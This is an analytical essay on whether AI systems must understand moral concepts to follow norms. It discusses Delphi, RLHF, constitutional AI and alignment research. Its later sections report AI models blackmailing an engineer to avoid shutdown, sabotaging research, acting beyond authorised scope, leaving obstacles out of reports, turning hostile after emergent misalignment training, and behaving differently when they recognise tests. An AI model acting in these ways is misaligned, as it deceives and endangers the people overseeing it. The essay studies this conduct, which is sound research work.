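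According to Hills, Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which consists of abilities. Sliwa's later paper *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* lists these abilities as giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on farms, someone who understands this can explain it in their own words and work out what it implies for eggs from caged hens. Eleanor can't do that from her friend's answer alone.

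A system that has only learned which verdicts people give is in much the same position as Eleanor, and it also learns people's mistakes. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares it to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. That system would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and wouldn't be competent at mathematics.

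Hills's distinction helps explain why the precondition argument seems stronger for some norms than for others. A system may need only a reliable source to learn that an action is wrong, but to understand why, it needs the concepts that the reasons contain, such as suffering or consent. Without them, it couldn't follow the explanation, let alone extend it to a new case.

Sliwa disagrees with Hills. She argues that relying on other people's moral judgment is no worse in general than relying on their judgment about other things. She also thinks Hills defines moral understanding too narrowly, partly because Hills's definition can't explain why first-hand experience matters to it. If experience matters, a system might be able to give and follow every moral explanation and still lack something that people have, though that wouldn't necessarily make it worse at following norms.

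### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Even a system that grasped both the norms and the reasons for them might not act on them. The best-known defence of this possibility is the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such a system might learn a great deal about human ethics to help it predict who might interfere with the counting, without caring about ethics itself.

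One reason to accept the thesis comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom says that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a system could be excellent at planning and lack the ability to comprehend them fully. Someone could still say that the sand counter doesn't really understand cruelty if it isn't moved to avoid it. But people would have just as much reason to fear the sand counter, whatever they called the ability it lacked.

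Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be cleanly separated from goals. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that a system could surpass people at every mental task yet have no goals until someone inserts them. In people, intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She concludes that a generally intelligent system's goals would probably have to develop the way people's do.

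The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while Mitchell's doubt is about which systems people are likely to build. Bostrom also notes that his thesis doesn't imply that giving a system a particular goal would be easy. Mitchell's evidence comes from human beings, who in Bostrom's view make up a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. It counts against assuming that developers could build the intelligence first and choose the goals afterwards, but it doesn't show that a system with humanlike concepts would come to share human values, since many people understand honesty and still lie.

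Understanding an instruction doesn't give a system a reason to follow it. This is a difficulty for people who hope to avoid the problem by telling a highly intelligent system to do what they mean, on the grounds that it should be able to work out what that is. Developers would first have to build a system that pursues what people mean, without help from the finished system's understanding.

That reply was stronger when people imagined programmers writing an AI system's goals by hand. A language model learns a good deal about honesty from text before its developers train it on feedback, so they can use that knowledge to judge its answers during feedback training. Grasping the concept can help developers train the model to be honest, though it doesn't make the model honest by itself. This is close to what Mitchell meant by a first step.

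An AI system does seem to need the relevant concept to be moved by a norm rather than merely behave in line with it. Developers might train a system to avoid lies in familiar situations by penalising particular phrases, but it couldn't aim at honesty in an unfamiliar situation without some way of representing what honesty is. A system that represents honesty well might still not aim at it, and could instead use that representation to give answers that its graders will think are honest.

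## What happens when AI systems are taught ethical norms?

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an online system that answered moral questions from the public. Given "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi answered, "it's bad". Its developers had trained it on people's moral judgements rather than a theory of ethics. Delphi shows how far a system can get with norms by learning from examples, whatever one thinks of the argument that concepts must come first.

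### Learning from 1.7 million judgements

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a system called Delphi from a Google language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. For each situation, Delphi learned to give a rating (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

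The researchers then tested Delphi on 1,000 situations from the collection that had been left out of its training. Crowdworkers judged 92.8% of its answers correct, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. Part of this gap probably arose because Delphi had been trained on the kind of answer the crowdworkers gave, since GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples.

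Delphi also changed its answers when the details changed. It called speaking loudly in a library rude, but had no objection if the library was no longer in use. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind. When they added a detail to a simple situation, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, but by a similar amount only 74.5% of the time. Varied training data helped here. A smaller version trained only on simple situations scored 87.1%, while one trained on both simple and detailed situations scored 89.7% with a seventh of the data.

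### Changing a fact and changing the words

A system that applies a moral concept should change its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes and keep it when only the wording changes. Delphi's published answers include responses to a pair of prompts that differ in a morally relevant fact and a pair that differ only in wording.

| | Situation | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different fact | Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
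| | Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Different wording | Torturing a cat in secret | It's cruel |
| | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | It's okay |

In the first pair, the bear's death saves a life in one case and only amuses someone in the other, so Delphi's verdict should have changed, and it did. In the second pair, the cat suffers equally in both cases and nobody sees it in either, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

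The first pair alone can't show whether Delphi weighed the child's life against the bear's. A program could get both cases right by adding up a score for each phrase, such as −2 for "killing a bear", +3 for "to save a child" and +1 for "to please a child". These invented scores total +1 for the first case and −1 for the second. If "exploding a nuclear bomb" scores −5, the program also agrees with Delphi that doing this to save a child is wrong. People weigh harms against benefits too, but they weigh what happens, whereas this program scores phrases. The second pair can distinguish between these two methods because it describes the same events in different phrases.

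Other mistakes also suggest that Delphi relied partly on phrases. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021) reports that Delphi approved of "performing genocide" if it "creates jobs", and that its judgment of killing a bear was correct unless the bear was ugly. It judged drum practice acceptable at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate Delphi's limits, so the examples don't show how often it failed.

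Sometimes it is harder to tell whether a change in wording also changes the meaning. The researchers gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that some group has a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, but with only 0.2% when the researchers changed "have" to "should have". The first wording can describe the world as it is, while the second describes how it ought to be. Someone who understood that difference might well answer them differently, so Delphi's answers are not necessarily inconsistent.

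Jiang and colleagues also built a version of Delphi that checks its answers for consistency. It rephrases a situation, breaks it into parts, and collects Delphi's judgement of each. It then adds verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the answer that best resolves the contradictions. This version scored 3.7 points higher on morally charged questions that visitors had used to make Delphi fail, and 2 points lower on ordinary ones. But the developers had to specify which considerations matter, much as Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote Copycat's concepts in by hand.

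### Reporting opinions or issuing norms?

Visitors soon got Delphi to make offensive statements, and according to an article from the Carnegie Council, a disclaimer appeared on its website within days. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) objected to the whole project. Delphi's developers said it only described what people think. Talat and colleagues replied that the answer "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act, whatever the developers intend.

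They also argued that the training data mixed moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is sensible medical advice but not a moral verdict. Jiang and colleagues included such judgements deliberately, because some psychologists see no clear line between moral norms and social conventions. That reason justifies including judgements about table manners, but not about allergies. A system that uses "bad" for both a health risk and a betrayal may have learned something broader and vaguer than the moral concept.

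Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) call models of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy" in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the peer-reviewed version of the critique. At best, such a model reproduces the opinions of one population at one time. Averaging people's current opinions leaves out the argument and dissent through which they work out ethical norms. A model also can't take responsibility for its verdicts.

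A revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* compares Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports the moral opinions of thousands of people without endorsing them. It also rejects the argument that conflicting judgements can't lead to a consistent ethics. Moral philosophers usually start from conflicting intuitions, then revise both the intuitions and general principles until they fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

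The developers are right that conflicting judgements can be a starting point for revision, but they concede that Delphi doesn't carry it out. The comparison with a survey is less convincing, because a survey shows how many people gave each answer, while Delphi gives a single verdict that hides the disagreement. The developers also suggest that averaging many moral judgements might approach the truth, as averaging many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar does. That works only if people's errors tend to cancel out, and widely shared prejudices don't cancel out.

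### How developers teach norms now

Companies now train general-purpose models to follow norms in their own answers and actions. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers, $a$ and $b$, and a second network, called a preference model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

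If $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 0, the preference model predicts that people will choose $a$ about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Like other preference data, these comparisons don't record people's reasons.

A second method uses written principles. In the version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, called constitutional AI, a model uses a principle to criticise and rewrite its own answer. Then a model, instead of a person, compares answers and chooses the one that fits the principles better. This lets developers write a norm down once instead of relying on thousands of people to convey it through their choices.

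The newest approach also teaches the reasons for a norm. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's principles with a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from a simple list of rules. The document explains that Anthropic develops AI despite considering it dangerous because it believes that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the forefront. In its announcement, Anthropic predicts that explaining its intentions will make Claude more likely to develop good values, but warns that Claude may not always live up to the document.

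### Do reasons work better than examples?

Anthropic has tested this prediction on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using fictional scenarios in which an AI system with a strong goal can achieve it unethically. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. All the figures below are Anthropic's own.

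| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows come closest to a direct comparison. In both sets of examples, the AI always behaved well. To produce the better set, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, which they removed before training. With these instructions, the AI in the examples was more likely to discuss its values instead of simply ignoring the temptation.

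The last row is more striking because its examples contain no temptations for an AI. In them, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Learning to advise other people evidently changed how the model acted when it faced its own dilemma. We would expect this kind of generalisation if the model had learned a norm rather than a list of forbidden actions.

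Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". Their experiments only partly support this, because the extra instructions changed more than the amount of explanation. The most effective set included instructions to oppose deception, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people. The better examples therefore probably conveyed somewhat different values as well as the reasons for them.

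The advice experiment raises the same question. Claude wrote each piece of advice and then revised it to fit the constitution. When a model was trained on the unrevised advice, its rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The unrevised advice presumably gave reasons too, so giving reasons isn't enough. The content of the reasons, or how well they support the advice, must matter a great deal.

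Training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misconduct on the test, but not in a broader set of checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the newer methods. As with the grid puzzles, practice on a particular kind of test can raise the score without improving the general ability as much.

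In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. None of this material was written with blackmail in mind, but the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests that they hadn't just memorised it. But even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked "what Claude thinks" and "what you think".

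The models also misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Someone who understands why blackmail is wrong doesn't think it's less wrong when the blackmailer has a different name. The models seem to have learned the norm partly as a fact about the character Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work, that other companies might get different results, and that their tests can't rule out misconduct in situations they didn't test. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between examples with and without reasons.

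### When bad conduct spreads

Training can also make bad conduct generalise. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

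One of their control experiments changed only a morally relevant fact. The assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class they were teaching. The bad conduct hardly spread. The effect therefore depended on whether the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it, since the code was the same in both cases.

This is good evidence that the model represents something that a concealed security flaw and contempt for people have in common, possibly a general concept of bad conduct. If a model has such a concept, becoming more willing to act badly in every way may be a simpler change than learning to act badly only when writing code.

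Another possibility is that the model learned to play a kind of character. Its original training text includes many villains, and someone who deliberately plants a security flaw may resemble them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, supports this explanation. The researchers produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in other fields, and found an internal feature that was most active on text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening that feature made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training misaligned models on a few hundred good examples also largely restored good behaviour. The effect of Claude's name on its conduct fits this explanation too.

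A third explanation is that any further training weakens what developers taught a model about safety. This doesn't fit the control experiments well, since training on secure code didn't have the effect. Models trained to accept harmful requests also behaved differently from those trained on flawed code, which still refused many such requests.

The first two explanations are compatible, because a model might need some concept of bad conduct to recognise a villain. But any such concept seems cruder than a person's. People distinguish carelessness from dishonesty and dishonesty from cruelty, and they don't expect a dishonest programmer to want humanity enslaved. A better test would be to train a model on one kind of wrongdoing and see whether its misconduct spreads first to similar kinds. If training on dishonesty led to more lying well before it led to more cruelty, the model would seem to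 distinguish wrongs roughly as people do.

### Do models judge cases for the right reasons?

Delphi was an early system, but later chatbots had a similar sensitivity to wording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models from 2024 with people on realistic moral dilemmas. In the first of their four studies, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more inclined to recommend doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome.

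A second study found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Suppose a woman discovers that her sister's husband is having an affair. She could ask "Should I tell her?" or "Should I keep it from her?" A model with a strong enough bias towards "no" would advise her to keep quiet if she asked the first question and to tell her sister if she asked the second. The people in the study didn't show this bias. The models' bias also appeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

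They also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. The biases probably came from that training, which is also when developers teach norms. Perhaps raters preferred cautious answers, and the models learned to say "no" out of habit instead of learning when caution is appropriate. The study doesn't establish this, and it didn't test today's reasoning models.

Haas and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a way to test for this kind of failure in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning it found in text, which they call the facsimile problem. This resembles Potemkin understanding, except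 that even the model's explanation of a particular verdict may be an imitation.

They recommend testing a model on cases that it is unlikely to have encountered but that resemble familiar ones. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A good answer might discuss what it would mean for the child's grandfather to be its biological father. A model that objected to incest would be responding to a superficial resemblance, since nobody in the case has sex with a relative. Testers would also vary both relevant and irrelevant details, and check that only the relevant ones change the model's verdict.

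Delphi meets this standard in the bear example but not in the cat example. A single pair proves little, as the invented phrase scores showed, but it would be much harder for a model to get hundreds of unfamiliar pairs right without responding to the facts. Haas and colleagues also point out that reasonable people and cultures disagree about many cases, so a competent model may need to recognise a range of acceptable answers. Their article proposes research and doesn't report how current models perform.

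### Knowing a limit and crossing it

In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, one model applied the concept of blackmail correctly but still broke the norm against it. It wrote that using the engineer's secret "could be considered blackmail", then decided that its goal was important enough to go ahead. If such explanations reflect how the model reached its decision, the later training probably changed how much weight it gave to the norm rather than teaching it what blackmail is.

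The same distinction applies to a more recent test, which OpenAI published when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The test measured whether models stay within their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model never exceeded that scope, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded it 48% of the time without its usual safeguards.

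Later that month, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope or for telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission.

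A model could fail like this in two ways. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find out why a delivery is late, and the assistant cancels the order and places a new one. It might have misunderstood what the user authorised, or it might have recognised that the user hadn't authorised a new order and placed one anyway because that would solve the problem. Testers could check by asking the model in a separate session whether the request covers a new order. If it said no but still placed one when given the task, the problem would be in following the norm.

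OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-6.1 Astra to show which kind of failure was more common. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on a task, and that OpenAI finds it hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. If training for persistence caused the problem, the model may have understood its limits as well as its predecessor did but given them less weight. That is a guess, and OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

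The evidence about GPT-6 Astra itself is clearer. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, without the usual safeguards, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. The model never exceeded its scope in its developer's test.

OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. By then it had also resumed training its most capable models, which it had paused after a series of security incidents, and had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely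 to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can tell a test from real work might follow a norm only when it thinks someone is checking, so a good score is weaker evidence that it would follow the norm in real work.
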